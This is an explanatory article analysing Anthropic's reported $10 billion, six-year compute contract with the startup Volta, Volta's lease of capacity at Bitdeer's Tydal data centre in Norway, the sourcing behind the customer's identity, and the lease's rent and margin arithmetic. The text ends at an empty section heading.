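# Anthropic's $10 billion reservation of computing power from Volta

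## What was agreed, who is involved and the terms needed to follow it

On 4 August 2026 Bloomberg reported that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude AI models, had signed a $10 billion contract for computing power with Volta, a cloud company that started that January. The contract runs for six years, and the computers will be in a data centre in Tydal, Norway, owned by the Bitcoin miner Bitdeer. Volta had announced the deal earlier that day but identified the customer only as an "AI Lab". People who asked for anonymity because the deal was not public named Anthropic to Bloomberg, whose story The Business Times ran as *Anthropic inks US$10 billion computing deal with new cloud startup*.

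Volta's chief executive, Ricard Boada, declined to identify the client that day, and Anthropic declined to comment. Reuters repeated Anthropic's name in *AI cloud startup Volta valued at $2.4 billion*, but warned that it had not been able to verify the client's identity. The rest of the outline is better supported, since Volta and Bitdeer each published an account of their own part.

Anthropic is buying compute, meaning computing power for training and running AI models. It will have the use of GPUs, the chips that do most of the calculation in such models, over a period of years. The GPUs at Tydal are to come from Nvidia's newest line, Vera Rubin. Bloomberg attributes Anthropic's demand for compute to the growing number of businesses and consumers who use Claude for coding and other work.

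Volta is a neocloud, a newer cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips, unlike the large general clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The Next Web's *Nvidia and Dell back AI cloud startup Volta at a $2.4bn valuation* also classes it as a neocloud, but adds that finance is about as large a part of the business as hardware. Its founders, Boada and Sofia Gumuzio, came from the asset manager Brookfield. At its launch, Volta had around 100 staff in London, Palo Alto and New York, and had raised $300 million at a valuation of $2.4 billion. The Norwegian contract is worth about four times that valuation. Nvidia was one of the lead investors, and the family office of Michael Dell, the founder of the computer maker Dell Technologies, also invested. Nvidia and Dell are also among the suppliers.

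Bitdeer, the landlord, is a Nasdaq-listed Singapore company that has been in Norway since 2018. Like a number of other Bitcoin miners, it is converting some of its sites to AI as Bitcoin prices slump, but it has not gone very far yet. Only $20.4 million of the $320.7 million in revenue it reported for the third quarter of 2026 came from renting out AI computing, according to The Block's *Bitdeer reports record Q3 revenue as net loss widens to $125.5 million* (2026).

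### The chain of contracts

TheEnergyMag's *Anthropic Deal Underpins Bitdeer’s $4.7 Billion Norway AI Lease* gives the clearest account of the arrangement, in which Anthropic buys computing services from Volta, and Volta separately leases data-centre capacity from Bitdeer. The two agreements run for different lengths of time. Anthropic has no reported contract with the owner of the building. The arrangement also includes a supply of machines and a set of bank guarantees.

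Under the first agreement, Anthropic pays Volta $10 billion over six years for the use of working computers. Bloomberg attributed the six-year figure to Volta, which left the length out of its launch release. Because this is a service, Volta has to install the machines and keep them running. To do that, it has software from Genesis Cloud, a European GPU cloud dating from 2018, whose technology it bought earlier in the year.

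The companies did not say in their announcements how the $10 billion is spread over the six years, or whether the customer pays any of it in advance. Advance payment would not be unusual. In August Bitdeer (2026) announced a five-year contract, with expected revenue of about $400 million, for about half of a small data centre in Malaysia where it rents out GPUs itself. It said it typically expects customers' prepayments under such contracts to cover more than half of the capital spending.

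It is also unclear how much of the $10 billion is for Tydal. According to TheEnergyMag, the companies have not disclosed that share or whether Volta will use other sites. All of it seems likely to be for Tydal, because Volta described a $10 billion partnership to develop one project, the Norwegian one, which it called the first in a broader pipeline. However, that description comes from a launch announcement, which is weaker evidence than the contract would be.

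Volta has taken a colocation lease to house the machines. In such a lease, the landlord supplies the building, the power connection and the cooling, and the tenant brings its own computers. The landlord is Tydal Data Center AS, a subsidiary of Bitdeer, and the tenant is Volta Tydal AS, a subsidiary of Volta. Bitdeer (2026) announced the lease, also on 4 August, and put the payments at about $4.7 billion over 16 years, plus the cost of electricity.

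At Tydal, Bitdeer earns rent from Volta and leaves the chips to its tenant. It could in principle have bought the GPUs and rented them out itself, as it does in Malaysia. The list of sites published with its second-quarter results marks the Malaysian site it already runs as "AI Cloud" and Volta's part of Tydal as "Colocation" (Bitdeer, 2026).

Data centre landlords let space by electrical power more than by floor area, because power limits how many chips a hall can run. Two figures are reported for Volta's part of the Tydal campus, and both are correct. The gross figure, 133 megawatts, is all the power that Volta's part can draw. The IT figure, 121 megawatts, is the power that reaches the computers; the other 12 go to cooling and the building's other needs. Volta used the gross figure in its launch announcement, and most of the press followed it, while Bitdeer prices its lease on the IT figure.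 Anyone calculating an amount of money per megawatt has to check which figure was used.

Volta plans to install Nvidia GPUs in the halls, TheEnergyMag reported. Bitdeer named Dell as the "technology provider" without saying what that role covers. Dell sells servers that contain Nvidia's chips, so it will probably deliver finished systems that Volta pays for. In their announcements, neither Volta nor Bitdeer gave a price for the equipment or said who will own it.

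Bitdeer, Volta's landlord, said in August that it expected affiliates of J.P. Morgan and another large financial institution to arrange letters of credit for about $1.3 billion to support Volta's obligations under the lease. A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay a creditor up to a set sum if the bank's client does not, so Bitdeer could turn to the banks if Volta stopped paying its rent. Volta would presumably pay the banks a fee, which Bitdeer did not disclose. Anthropic's contract is separate from the lease, and Bitdeer mentioned no bank promise to Anthropic.

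Bitdeer owns the halls, Nvidia makes the chips and Dell apparently builds the systems, so Volta's role is largely financial. In *Investing in Volta*, Raghuram and Xu (2026) credit Volta with bringing together the site, the debt and the project equity for Norway. Project equity is owners' money that goes into one development rather than the company as a whole. The piece was written for Andreessen Horowitz, which co-led Volta's latest funding round, and is as much an advertisement as an analysis, but its description matches the contracts. Volta has to pay for a hall full of GPUs before the customer can use them, then recover the cost from the customer over several years.

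Bitdeer aims to hand over the first half of the capacity by 31 December 2026 and the second half by 31 March 2027. The Block reported that Bitdeer's finance chief, Michael Potter, said on 10 November that construction at Tydal remained on target.

### Reserving compute, renting it by the hour and owning it

Anthropic has reportedly bought reserved capacity, which is computing power that a provider sets aside for one customer for a fixed term. It could instead have rented GPUs by the hour, or built a data centre and filled it with its own chips.

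A customer who rents GPUs by the hour starts them up when there is work and shuts them down afterwards. Rental is billed by the GPU-hour, the use of one GPU for one hour. People in the industry also use this unit to compare contracts that are not billed hourly; a single GPU at Tydal, running continuously for six years, would supply about 52,600 GPU-hours. The customer pays nothing for hours it does not use, but the price has to cover the provider's idle time, and when demand is high there may be no GPUs to rent.

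Raghuram and Xu say that in 2026 big technology companies had bought up much of the short-term and on-demand supply, leaving startups to pay high prices or join a waiting list. They have an obvious interest in describing the market this way, and they offer no figures. Even so, a purchase of this size could hardly be made on demand, because no provider is likely to keep 121 megawatts of new GPUs idle in case someone wants them briefly.

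By contrast, a company that owns its computing equipment finds the land and the grid connection, pays for the building and chips or borrows to do so, hires people to run them, and keeps whatever the equipment is still worth at the end. Volta argues in its sales pitch that only the world's largest technology companies can finance this from their own balance sheets, so AI labs depend on scarce cloud capacity. It called financing the main constraint on AI infrastructure, ahead of demand, power and chips.

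The pitch fits a small startup better than it fits Anthropic, which had raised $65 billion in a single funding round earlier in the year, according to Bloomberg. Anthropic could pay for a data centre of this size, but it would also have to find a site with power available soon, and the money it spent building in Norway would not be available for research or for compute elsewhere. Reserving capacity spreads the cost over the years of use and leaves the construction and borrowing to somebody else.

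In return, the customer makes a commitment. How binding it is depends on the contract, particularly on whether it is take-or-pay, which means that the customer must pay for the reserved capacity whether or not it uses it. Under such a term, Anthropic would owe Volta the same amount for a month even if half the GPUs at Tydal sat idle. Neither Volta nor Bitdeer mentioned a take-or-pay term in its announcement, and the contract is not public. It would be wrong to assume there is one, though it would be natural for Volta's lenders to ask for it.

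Those lenders are probably the best explanation for the six-year term. Anthropic has not given its reasons, but Raghuram and Xu describe how data centres are generally financed. Builders pay for construction overwhelmingly with debt, and lenders decide how much to advance by looking at the contracts customers have already signed. Before committing billions of dollars, lenders want a creditworthy customer who has committed for about five years. A customer who signed for only twelve months would give the builder very little to borrow against, and the data centre might never be built. On this view, customers who want new capacity have to make a long commitment, and six years is close to the usual length. Bitdeer's Malaysian contract, for far less computing, runs for five.

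Besides helping to get the site built, the reservation would assure Anthropic years ahead of a given block of GPUs, so it would not have to bid for them again each time the market tightened. That is most valuable to a company that expects its need for compute to keep growing, and Anthropic's other deals suggest that it does. By August it had also made computing agreements with SpaceX, the chipmaker Advanced Micro Devices and the cloud company Akamai, and was in talks with Meta. In return, Anthropic gives up the freedom to change its plans. If Nvidia brings out a much better chip in 2029, Anthropic will still be paying for Vera Rubin machines at Tydal, unless the contract lets it exchange them.

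## What the press report and Volta's own statements establish

Nearly all public information about the contract comes from two texts published on 4 August, Volta's launch release and a Bloomberg report later that day. Other outlets combined the two almost immediately, so readers can easily mistake an anonymous source's claim for a company's.

### What each party stated on 4 August

In its release, Volta described the $10 billion as a partnership with the unnamed lab to develop an "AI factory", the industry's term for a data centre built around AI chips, with 133 megawatts of Vera Rubin systems in Norway. Bitdeer's Norwegian subsidiary confirmed the site, size and equipment the same day, but not the $10 billion. According to StorageReview's *Volta Comes Out of Stealth With a $10B AI Lab Partnership*, the details Volta left out include the deployment schedule, the number of GPUs, the network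 design and the contract terms.

Volta also did not explain what the $10 billion measures. It could be the customer's total payments, but because Volta described a partnership "to develop" a data centre, it could also be the value of the buildings and chips. Besides naming Anthropic, Bloomberg's anonymous sources removed most of this doubt. In the version that The Business Times carried, they described a $10 billion deal for computing capacity and a signed contract under which Anthropic will use a data centre that Volta manages. The Next Web attributed a similar account to Volta itself, reporting that the company had signed a contract to supply cloud capacity.

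In November, Haakon Bryhni, the chairman of Bitdeer's Tydal subsidiary, gave a much larger figure in an interview with the Norwegian engineering magazine Teknisk Ukeblad. He spoke of an investment of 500 billion kroner (roughly $52 billion), as Viseth (2026) reported in *Hvis du er et elektron, er Tydal veldig sentralt*. The figure was based on Volta's description of the investment as about ten times the value of Tydal's own contract, which Bryhni put at 45 billion kroner or slightly more. No provider would spend $52 billion at one site to earn $10 billion there in six years. Either somebody misspoke or the figure covers much more than Tydal, so it should not be compared with the $10 billion.

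The source of the contract's six-year length is the least clear of all the terms. The release does not give the length. Bloomberg and The Next Web attributed it to Volta, while Reuters credited Bloomberg. Wowtale's *Volta Announces $10B AI Infrastructure Deal, Reportedly With Anthropic* (2026) treats it as a media report that neither company has confirmed. Volta probably told reporters the length in an interview or a briefing, in which case the figure comes from Volta, but only second-hand.

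Bitdeer, like Boada and Anthropic, would not tell reporters who the customer was. According to Digi.no's *Gigantkontrakt for KI-datasenter* (2026), Bryhni, the chairman, would gladly have named the customer, but the agreement does not allow it. The refusals are therefore poor evidence of who the customer was, because people under such a clause would decline to answer in any case.

Bryhni went further than Volta by describing the customer as a leading American AI lab that will supply AI services to Europe and have many customers in Norway.

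### Whether anyone has confirmed the name since

According to Viseth, the customer's identity was still secret on 20 November. Viseth cites only Bloomberg for Anthropic's name and quotes no comment on Bloomberg's report from the chairman, Bryhni, who by then had had three and a half months to confirm or correct it. A month earlier, Evertiq's *I norska Tydal bygger Bitdeer AI-datacenter för 45 miljarder* (2026) described the customer only as an American AI lab. That article relied on the Tydal subsidiary's press release from August, so it is not evidence of a new refusal to name the customer.

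Meanwhile much of the press began treating one news organisation's report that Anthropic was the customer as fact. The headline Young (2026) published the next morning, *Six-month-old Volta strikes $10bn deal with Anthropic*, has no qualifier. Verdict wrote that Bloomberg's report had "revealed" the lab. Fossen (2026), in *Anthropic er trolig kunden i Tydal*, was more careful and called Anthropic the probable customer.

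By 27 August, *JPMorgan leads a $5B debt package for Volta's AI data centre buildout* (Stanciuc, 2026) stated as fact that Anthropic was the customer. It also said Anthropic signed days after Volta left stealth, the period in which a startup works without publicity. That cannot be right, since Volta announced the contract in the same release that ended its stealth period. In October, Asianet Newsable's *This Nvidia-Backed Cloud Computing Firm Is Reportedly In Talks* listed the Volta deal among Anthropic's established supply contracts. The companies had said nothing new in the meantime to justify the added confidence.

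### How well the identification holds up

*Anthropic's Reported $10B Volta AI Deal in Norway* (Ticong, 2026) sets Bloomberg's report about Anthropic beside a separate announcement by Volta of the same value. The accounts also seem to match closely on site and date, but most of the match means little because Bloomberg took the Norwegian site, the 133 megawatts, the Vera Rubin chips and the six years from Volta. Bloomberg's anonymous sources contributed Anthropic's name, the link to Volta and perhaps the amount, which Volta had already made public.

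Bryhni's description is a better test, because it didn't come from Bloomberg's sources. It excludes the Chinese labs and European ones such as Mistral, leaving only a handful of American companies. Google and Meta mostly build their own data centres, and SpaceX, which has an AI division, has enough computing power to sell some to Anthropic. OpenAI is the serious alternative, because like Anthropic it buys from both newer and large cloud companies and could sign a $10 billion deal.

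The customer's finances support the same conclusion. Raghuram and Xu state that Volta arranged the Norwegian financing without a "backstop" from Nvidia or a hyperscaler (one of the very large cloud companies), meaning that neither promised to cover the payments if the customer failed to make them. Lenders would then have to rely on the customer's own credit or on other support that Volta arranged. Very few AI labs could satisfy them. Anthropic and OpenAI both could, so the public clues narrow the field to about two companies, and only Bloomberg's sources indicate which one it is.

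Judging how far to trust those sources takes some guesswork, because Bloomberg called them "people" and did not say whom they worked for. Quite a few people were in a position to know, since the banks and the investors putting $300 million into Volta would have wanted to know who its main customer was. Some of them also had a motive to talk, because Anthropic's name makes Volta look more credible and the agreement apparently prevents its partners from using it. That motive is a reason to be wary of any flattering detail, but a much weaker reason to suspect that somebody invented the customer, because Anthropic could have denied the story the same day.

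Bloomberg was also right in a similar case three weeks later. The cloud company Nscale had signed a $45 billion contract with a large technology company, and Bloomberg named Anthropic as the customer, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bloomberg: Aker-selskap inngikk stor datasenterkontrakt med Anthropic*. Nscale then filed for a stock-market listing, and its filings show about $44.6 billion in commitments from Anthropic, Asianet Newsable reported. This is only one case, but the reported customer is the same. Volta is a private startup and does not have to publish such filings, which may be why its customer is still officially secret.

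Wowtale reports that The Times also linked Anthropic to Volta's Norwegian project, but does not say whether the newspaper had its own sources. If it did, its report would be stronger evidence than all the later repetitions of Bloomberg's story.

Anthropic is very probably the customer, although Reuters warned in August that it could not verify the name, and that warning still applies. An announcement by another American lab that it was moving into Tydal would disprove the identification, and a denial from Anthropic would make it much less likely. If an intermediary signed the contract and Anthropic was only the eventual user, the identification would just need correcting, but that seems unlikely because Volta describes the AI lab itself as its partner.

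### How much of the $10 billion is for Norway

Volta's wording suggests that all of the $10 billion is for Tydal, although TheEnergyMag noted that the companies have not disclosed Tydal's share. Raghuram and Xu more explicitly describe a $10 billion partnership for a 133-megawatt deployment in Norway, and their firm presumably examined Volta's main contract closely before investing.

The Next Web is the main source for the claim that the contract extends beyond the Norwegian site. Its article on Volta's funding says the contract will run "partly" at Bitdeer's site in Norway, "with further sites planned in Texas and Wyoming". *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*, also in The Next Web, says Volta plans to supply Anthropic partly through Bitdeer, starting in Norway. On a literal reading, some of the $10 billion would go to American sites.

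But Texas and Wyoming also fit what Volta calls its development pipeline, which covers North America and Europe and has no announced connection with this customer. A journalist condensing a long announcement could easily have treated the pipeline as part of the contract. The later of the two articles credits Bloomberg for news of the deal, and Bloomberg's report, as The Business Times ran it, doesn't use the word "partly" or mention a second site.

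Volta and its investors know the contract, so their wording should count for more than The Next Web's, and the whole sum is probably for computing power in Norway. But as TheEnergyMag notes, nobody has said so outright. If part of the money is for somewhere else, Anthropic is paying less per megawatt at Tydal than the full sum implies.

### Volta's founders, staff and money

Boada and Gumuzio built Brookfield's platform for AI infrastructure, according to Raghuram and Xu. Boada brought experience in financing and developing data centres. Gumuzio, whose title is chief corporate development officer, brought contacts in land and power. These are the skills needed to finance and build a data centre. Volta relies on Genesis Cloud for the different skills needed to run a cloud service for a demanding customer.

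It is not quite clear what Volta acquired from Genesis Cloud. StorageReview and Wowtale refer to technology, while Raghuram and Xu write that Volta acquired the team. If Volta got the software without the people who ran it, it would have much less operating experience. The software seems suitable. It builds on Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running programs across many machines, and can manage clusters of "bare-metal" servers, which customers don't share. Raghuram and Xu report that Genesis had served more than 20,000 users. With that many users, most were probably small, and serving them is different from keeping a whole site running for a single AI lab.

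Volta's employees work on raising capital, developing sites, engineering and software. Digi.no, citing Volta's website, reported that Volta has its head office in Singapore and $250 million in committed capital. Neither detail matches Volta's launch announcement, so Digi.no may have used an outdated page or another company's website.

The $300 million came from a seed round and a Series A, which are normally a startup's first two rounds of venture investment. Accounts of who led them differ slightly:

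- Volta named four lead investors: Azora, Andreessen Horowitz, Altimeter and Nvidia. It listed Michael Dell's family office and Matter Venture Partners as further participants.
- In Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises a16z on Volta’s US$300 Million Series A* (2026), the law firm that advised Andreessen Horowitz named only its client and Altimeter as leaders. It put Nvidia among the participants and did not mention Azora.

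Volta was describing both rounds together and Latham & Watkins only the Series A, so Azora may have led the seed round. But the law firm assigned the entire $300 million to the Series A, which leaves the discrepancy partly unexplained. It is also uncertain whether Nvidia was a lead investor. Volta had an obvious interest in presenting the maker of its chips as one, and the law firm had less reason to slant its account.

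Azora, a Spanish asset manager with more than $20 billion in property and infrastructure, is also Volta's partner in a $5 billion "AI Infrastructure Program". Volta calls the money non-dilutive, meaning that the company does not have to give up shares to get it. Instead, pension funds and similar institutions would invest directly in individual data centres. Raghuram and Xu describe the programme as project equity, with bank debt on top. The Next Web describes it as a pool that Azora arranges from a mix of banks, which sounds more like debt.

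If Raghuram and Xu are right, Volta needs to borrow another large sum. That would fit Stanciuc's report, three weeks after the launch, that JPMorgan was sounding out lenders about $5 billion of debt for Volta. Stanciuc could not establish whether this was the Azora money or a second $5 billion. It is also unclear how much investors have committed to the programme, because Volta said only that it had "established" the programme to provide $5 billion. Volta did not say that any of this would go to Tydal; it said the programme was for the "next generation" of its data centres.

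Volta claims more than one gigawatt of "near-term power capacity" in North America and Europe, and aims to have several gigawatts running by 2030. The Next Web wrote that Volta had locked up a gigawatt, but Volta calls it a development pipeline, a looser term that can cover anything from a signed power agreement to a site still under negotiation. The total includes the Norwegian project, so more than 850 megawatts would have to come from sites for which Volta has announced no customer.

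### The investors' case and the missing track record

Raghuram and Xu argue that most large neoclouds sell to the biggest technology companies because lenders prefer creditworthy customers. Other providers would ask a customer with weaker credit to find a stronger company to guarantee its payments. Volta proposes to arrange the credit support, equity and debt itself. Raghuram and Xu's firm is backing Volta as a neocloud for "Little Tech", the firm's name for startups that compete with the biggest technology companies.

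Raghuram and Xu's main evidence is the Norwegian contract, which does not fit their argument very well. If the customer is Anthropic, Volta's first success was to finance computing for one of the best-funded startups in the world. Doing that without an outside guarantor is a real achievement, but it does not show that lenders would accept a customer whose money runs out in eighteen months, which is how they describe most startups. The contract is consistent with their account because they also count frontier labs among Volta's intended customers, but Volta has not yet shown that it can do the harder job of financing computing for startups with little money.

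The launch-day claim that Volta had already arranged the Norwegian financing looks premature. Ticong pointed out a day later that the campus was unfinished and the financing conditional. JPMorgan was still approaching lenders at the end of the month, although some or all of that debt may be for other sites.

The best argument for Volta is probably its founders' record. Andreessen Horowitz had largely avoided neoclouds and data-centre startups, and Raghuram told The Next Web that Boada and Gumuzio's history of financing projects and securing power had changed the firm's mind. That history is a fair reason to expect that Volta can raise money, but they built it at Brookfield, with a very large asset manager's capital and reputation behind them.

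Volta has no comparable record, because Tydal is its first project. It has never installed machines on this scale or kept them running for a customer of Anthropic's size. "There's going to be so many dead bodies and so much consolidation eventually," said Jamin Ball of Altimeter, one of Volta's backers, speaking of neoclouds in general.

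## What the landlord's disclosures show about the lease

Volta's landlord, Bitdeer, is a listed company and has disclosed far more than Volta has. It reported on Tydal at least four times in 2026: in a short notice on 29 June, in a release on 4 August that set out the lease's terms, and with its quarterly results on 10 August and 10 November. Outsiders can use these reports to work out the rent Volta owes each year, but not what Anthropic pays.

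### Why a listed company's statements carry more weight

If a company listed in the United States misleads its shareholders about something important, they can sue it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the market regulator, can punish it. On its call with analysts on 10 August, Bitdeer (2026) reported that it had raised $457 million from new shares in the second quarter and was preparing to offer up to $1 billion more. These share sales gave Bitdeer a reason to make the lease look attractive, but they also made a false figure much riskier, because buyers of the shares could have sued over it.

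Volta's launch announcement was publicity. Volta is a private company, so outsiders will have no published accounts to check for the $10 billion, though fraud law still applies to it and its investors presumably saw its contracts. Bitdeer will have to report the rent it receives once Volta starts paying. If the halls open on time, the first full quarter of rent should appear in Bitdeer's results for spring 2027.

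This extra weight does not extend to forecasts. US law gives companies considerable protection for "forward-looking statements" if they label them and warn of the risks. In its August release, Bitdeer put the delivery dates, the expected financial terms and the credit support in that category. The parties, the length of the lease and the agreed rate of payment are facts about a signed document, but whether the rent will arrive, what the building will cost to finish and how profitable it will be are predictions. Bitdeer's plans do change. In August it reported that it had fully redesigned an AI project in Tennessee, and its chief executive, Jihan Wu, told analysts that the project's early first phase had been dropped.

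### From the June signing to the August announcement

On 29 June Bitdeer (2026) announced that its Tydal subsidiary had signed a lease for the site. It did not disclose the tenant's name or the rent, and warned that the lease had "not yet become effective". The lease would take full effect only after certain events outside Bitdeer's control, known as conditions precedent. Among other things, the tenant still had to complete arrangements with an outside customer and with suppliers. Bitdeer gave no assurance that the conditions would be met, but it expected the lease to take effect within a month and planned to publish the commercial terms then.

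Signing a conditional lease first lets the startup hold the building while it settles the rest of the deal. An AI lab would hesitate to commit billions of dollars to a startup with no building, and the startup would be reluctant to owe 16 years of rent before it had a customer.

Neither Volta nor Anthropic has given a date for the customer's contract, but the June notice helps to date it. If the outstanding customer arrangement was the $10 billion contract, as it probably was, the two companies completed the deal after 29 June and by 4 August. They may already have signed by June and been waiting on a condition in that contract, so these dates are a better guide to when the deal was completed than to when it was signed.

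Bitdeer published the terms on 4 August, about a week later than it had expected. It wrote that its subsidiary "has executed" the lease. That does not settle whether the lease was in force, because Bitdeer had used the same verb in June for a lease that was not. The legal notes at the end of the August release also refer to a "planned colocation agreement". That phrase is probably standard wording that nobody updated, but Bitdeer never wrote in the release that the conditions had been met.

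The circumstances of the August release are better evidence than its verb of whether the lease had taken effect. Bitdeer had tied publication of the terms to the lease taking effect, and it then published them without repeating June's warning. Volta announced its customer the same day, and Bitdeer named Dell as the technology provider, so the customer and supplier arrangements both appeared to be in place. Bitdeer would have invited a lawsuit if it had advertised $4.7 billion of rent without mentioning that those conditions were still open. Investors took the release as news. Bitdeer's shares rose 23% before the market opened, according to The Block's *Bitdeer stock pops and drops on $4.7 billion AI data center lease* (2026), and TheEnergyMag put the day's gain at 12%.

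Lowenstein Sandler, one of the law firms that advised Bitdeer, also describes the lease without mentioning any unmet condition, but a law firm's notice about its own work is weak evidence that none remains. On the August call, Potter, Bitdeer's finance chief, said the lease "has now been executed" and then discussed the remaining work on the site.

The lease has therefore very probably been in effect since about 4 August. Bitdeer can still end it if Volta misses certain milestones for arranging the bank letters of credit, which were only "anticipated" in August. Bitdeer had apparently not ended the lease by 10 November, when Potter still described Tydal as on target, according to The Block.

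### What Volta and Bitdeer agreed

The lease is between two subsidiaries, so if the rent stopped, Bitdeer's claim would first be against Volta Tydal AS, a limited company whose only known business is this site. That helps explain why Bitdeer wanted banks to back the lease.

Volta may extend the 16-year lease once, by eight years, which would raise the lease's total value from about $4.7 billion to about $8.0 billion. It may also end the lease at the ten-year mark without a fee. Bitdeer will therefore collect the $8.0 billion only if Volta chooses to stay around the end of 2036 and to renew around the end of 2042.

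TheEnergyMag wrote that Volta can leave the lease "after year 10", which could mean at any time from then on. Bitdeer's release put the right to leave "at 10 years", and its chief strategy officer, Haris Basit, told analysts it came at the end of year ten. A single date seems more likely. It would also be better for Bitdeer, because Volta would be bound for another six years if it let the date pass. Bitdeer did not give the notice period in the release.

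Bitdeer put the $4.7 billion and the $8.0 billion in the opening summary of its release and the break right further down, among the financial details. The site table in its August results omits the break right and lists the lease as a 16-year one. Sandmark's *Bitdeer Tripled Its Mining Revenue, Lost Money on Every Line* argues that the break makes the contract "a different asset to borrow against". Bitdeer told Sandmark that it did not expect any meaningful effect on its financing plans, but did not say whether lenders apply a discount for the break, though they probably take it into account.

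Bitdeer calls the payment structure "modified gross". Volta pays a combined charge for rent and services, and Bitdeer covers the building's ordinary running costs out of it. Volta separately reimburses the full cost of electricity. A rise in Norwegian power prices would therefore raise costs for Volta, or for Anthropic if its contract with Volta passes the increase on, but would not change Bitdeer's income from the lease.

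Bitdeer has not published an estimate of the electricity bill. It paid an average of $44 per megawatt-hour across its operations in the second quarter, according to its results. At that price, 133 megawatts running all year would cost about $51 million. The price at Tydal may be quite different, and the halls will not always draw their maximum, but the bill is probably tens of millions of dollars a year on top of the rent.

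All 121 IT megawatts that Volta leases at Tydal, in Norway, are for a single end customer, the unnamed lab. The lease does not show whether the lab's $10 billion contract also covers capacity elsewhere.

Bitdeer also seems to know something about the customer's contract. When an analyst asked why it had chosen Volta, Basit mentioned the customer that Volta had obtained and "their contracts with the customer", along with Volta's speed and its approach to raising money. Bitdeer would hardly have cited the contracts without knowing at least their outline, so it is probably not just repeating Volta's publicity when it describes the customer as a leading AI lab.

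Volta's halls take up 133 of the campus's 180 gross megawatts. Bitdeer has kept the other 47 and, as of August, had not decided whether to lease them out or use them for its own GPUs. Basit reported "a lot of interest from Volta" in expanding the relationship but announced no agreement. Bitdeer keeps full ownership of the campus. It issued no shares or warrants (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) in the deal, so Volta did not get a hidden discount on the rent in the form of Bitdeer stock.

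### How $160 a kilowatt becomes $4.7 billion

Bitdeer gave an average rate of about $202 per kilowatt a month over the 16 years, with increases of 3% a year. It didn't give the starting rate, but these figures imply that it is about $160.

At $160 a month for each of 121,000 IT kilowatts, Volta would pay about $19.4 million a month, or $232 million in the first year. The rent would rise by 3% a year, to $239 million in the second year and $362 million in the sixteenth. The total over 16 years is the first year's rent multiplied by (1.03¹⁶ − 1) ÷ 0.03, or about 20.16. That comes to $4.68 billion, which Bitdeer rounds to $4.7 billion. Dividing the total by 121,000 kilowatts and 192 months gives the average of $202 per kilowatt per month.

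This calculation is slightly circular, because the $160 comes from the average. The extension provides an independent check. If the rent keeps rising by 3% a year for another eight years, the total over 24 years is $8.00 billion, exactly what Bitdeer announced. A flat rent of $202 would also produce $4.7 billion over 16 years, but only about $7.0 billion over 24.

| Year of the lease | Rate per kW a month | Rent for that year | Total paid since the start |
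|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $160 | $232 million | $0.2 billion |
| 6 | $185 | $269 million | $1.5 billion |
| 10 (break right) | $209 | $303 million | $2.7 billion |
| 16 (end of base term) | $249 | $362 million | $4.7 billion |
| 24 (end of extension) | $316 | $459 million | $8.0 billion |

These sums assume that all four halls open together. Bitdeer plans to deliver half of the capacity three months after the other half, and rent on the later half for those months would be about $29 million. Subtracting that would not change the rounded totals, but it would lower the rent for calendar year 2027 to roughly $203 million.

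Volta will pay less than the average at first. The monthly rate averages about $172 over the first six years and does not reach $202 until the ninth. A comparison between Tydal's rent and a lease signed elsewhere in 2026 is fair only if both figures are starting rates or both are averages over the term, since at Tydal the two differ by a quarter.

Volta's rent for the six years Anthropic has reportedly signed for would be about $1.5 billion, or 15% of the $10 billion if all of that money is for Tydal. Volta then has to keep paying until it can use the break right, and rent for years seven to ten comes to about $1.2 billion. TheEnergyMag pointed out that the companies have not disclosed what customer arrangements support the period after Anthropic's contract. Anthropic might renew, or Volta might find another customer, but on the public evidence Volta does not yet have one for those four years.

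Bitdeer's income from the first ten years, about $2.7 billion, is more certain than the other $2.0 billion, which depends on Volta choosing to stay and makes up more than two-fifths of the advertised total. Rent in the eleventh year would be about $215 per kilowatt. If similar space were cheaper elsewhere by then, Volta could leave or threaten to leave to negotiate a lower rent. If space had become more expensive, Volta could stay at the agreed price, and Bitdeer would have no right to raise it.

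Even the full $4.7 billion in rent is worth much less at the start of the lease, because much of it arrives in the late 2030s and early 2040s. Discounted at 8% a year, a rate chosen only for illustration, the 16 years of rent are worth about $2.5 billion at that point.

Bitdeer cautions that the total assumes "full performance" by both sides and is not revenue under US accounting rules. Those rules generally require a landlord to spread fixed rent increases evenly over the lease, so Bitdeer may report about $293 million a year, the lease's average, from the first full year, when it collects only $232 million in cash. If the break right meant Bitdeer had to treat the lease as lasting ten years, the yearly figure would be about $266 million.

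The $4.7 billion lease is also separate from the $2.9 billion "AI Cloud revenue backlog" that Bitdeer reported in November. That backlog comes from Bitdeer's GPU rental business and is too small to include the lease.

### What the 90% margin leaves out

Bitdeer expects a net operating income margin of about 90% on the lease. This margin is the share of expected colocation revenue left after property taxes, insurance and the direct costs of operating the property, but before most of the owner's other costs. On the average yearly rent of $293 million, a 90% margin would leave about $263 million and imply running costs of about $29 million.

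That is plausible for this kind of lease. The tenant supplies the computers and pays for the electricity, the largest expenses of an AI data centre, so the landlord's day-to-day costs are fairly low.

Bitdeer's treatment of electricity makes its margin look higher. It counts only rent and service payments in the contract's value, and it appears to leave the reimbursed power out of the margin as well. If Volta's electricity cost $51 million a year and Bitdeer counted it as both revenue and an expense, Bitdeer's income in dollars would be the same, but its margin would fall to about 77%. A landlord that includes power in its rent could therefore report a much lower margin than Bitdeer while earning just as much from the building.

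The larger omission from the 90% is the cost of developing the site and constructing the building. In August, Bitdeer still had to spend about $500 million on construction and fitting out, or roughly $4 million for each IT megawatt. Potter told analysts that the company had already put "hundreds of millions of dollars" into the site, partly for the AI data centre and partly to develop it originally for Bitcoin mining. Spread evenly over 16 years, the remaining $500 million alone would take about $31 million a year out of the $263 million. Over ten years, it would take $50 million a year.

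Bitdeer acknowledges in the release that the margin excludes depreciation, head-office costs and share-based pay. The formula also excludes interest and income tax. Across the whole company, general and administrative expenses were $34.3 million in the second quarter and interest was $32.5 million. Most of that is unrelated to Tydal, but Bitdeer plans to borrow more against the site and will pay the interest from the same rent.

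In the second quarter, Bitdeer earned $168.4 million from mining Bitcoin for itself and had $77.2 million left after electricity and other direct costs, a margin of 46%. Depreciation and share-based pay then took $79.8 million, leaving a small loss. These costs should have a much smaller effect at Tydal, because buildings last much longer than mining machines and the tenant bears the risk that the chips will age. If Volta pays, the lease will probably be very profitable for Bitdeer, but with a margin below 90% after all costs. Bitdeer did not forecast that profit, saying that items such as write-downs and share-based pay are too unpredictable.

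## What is known of the site, the power and the chips

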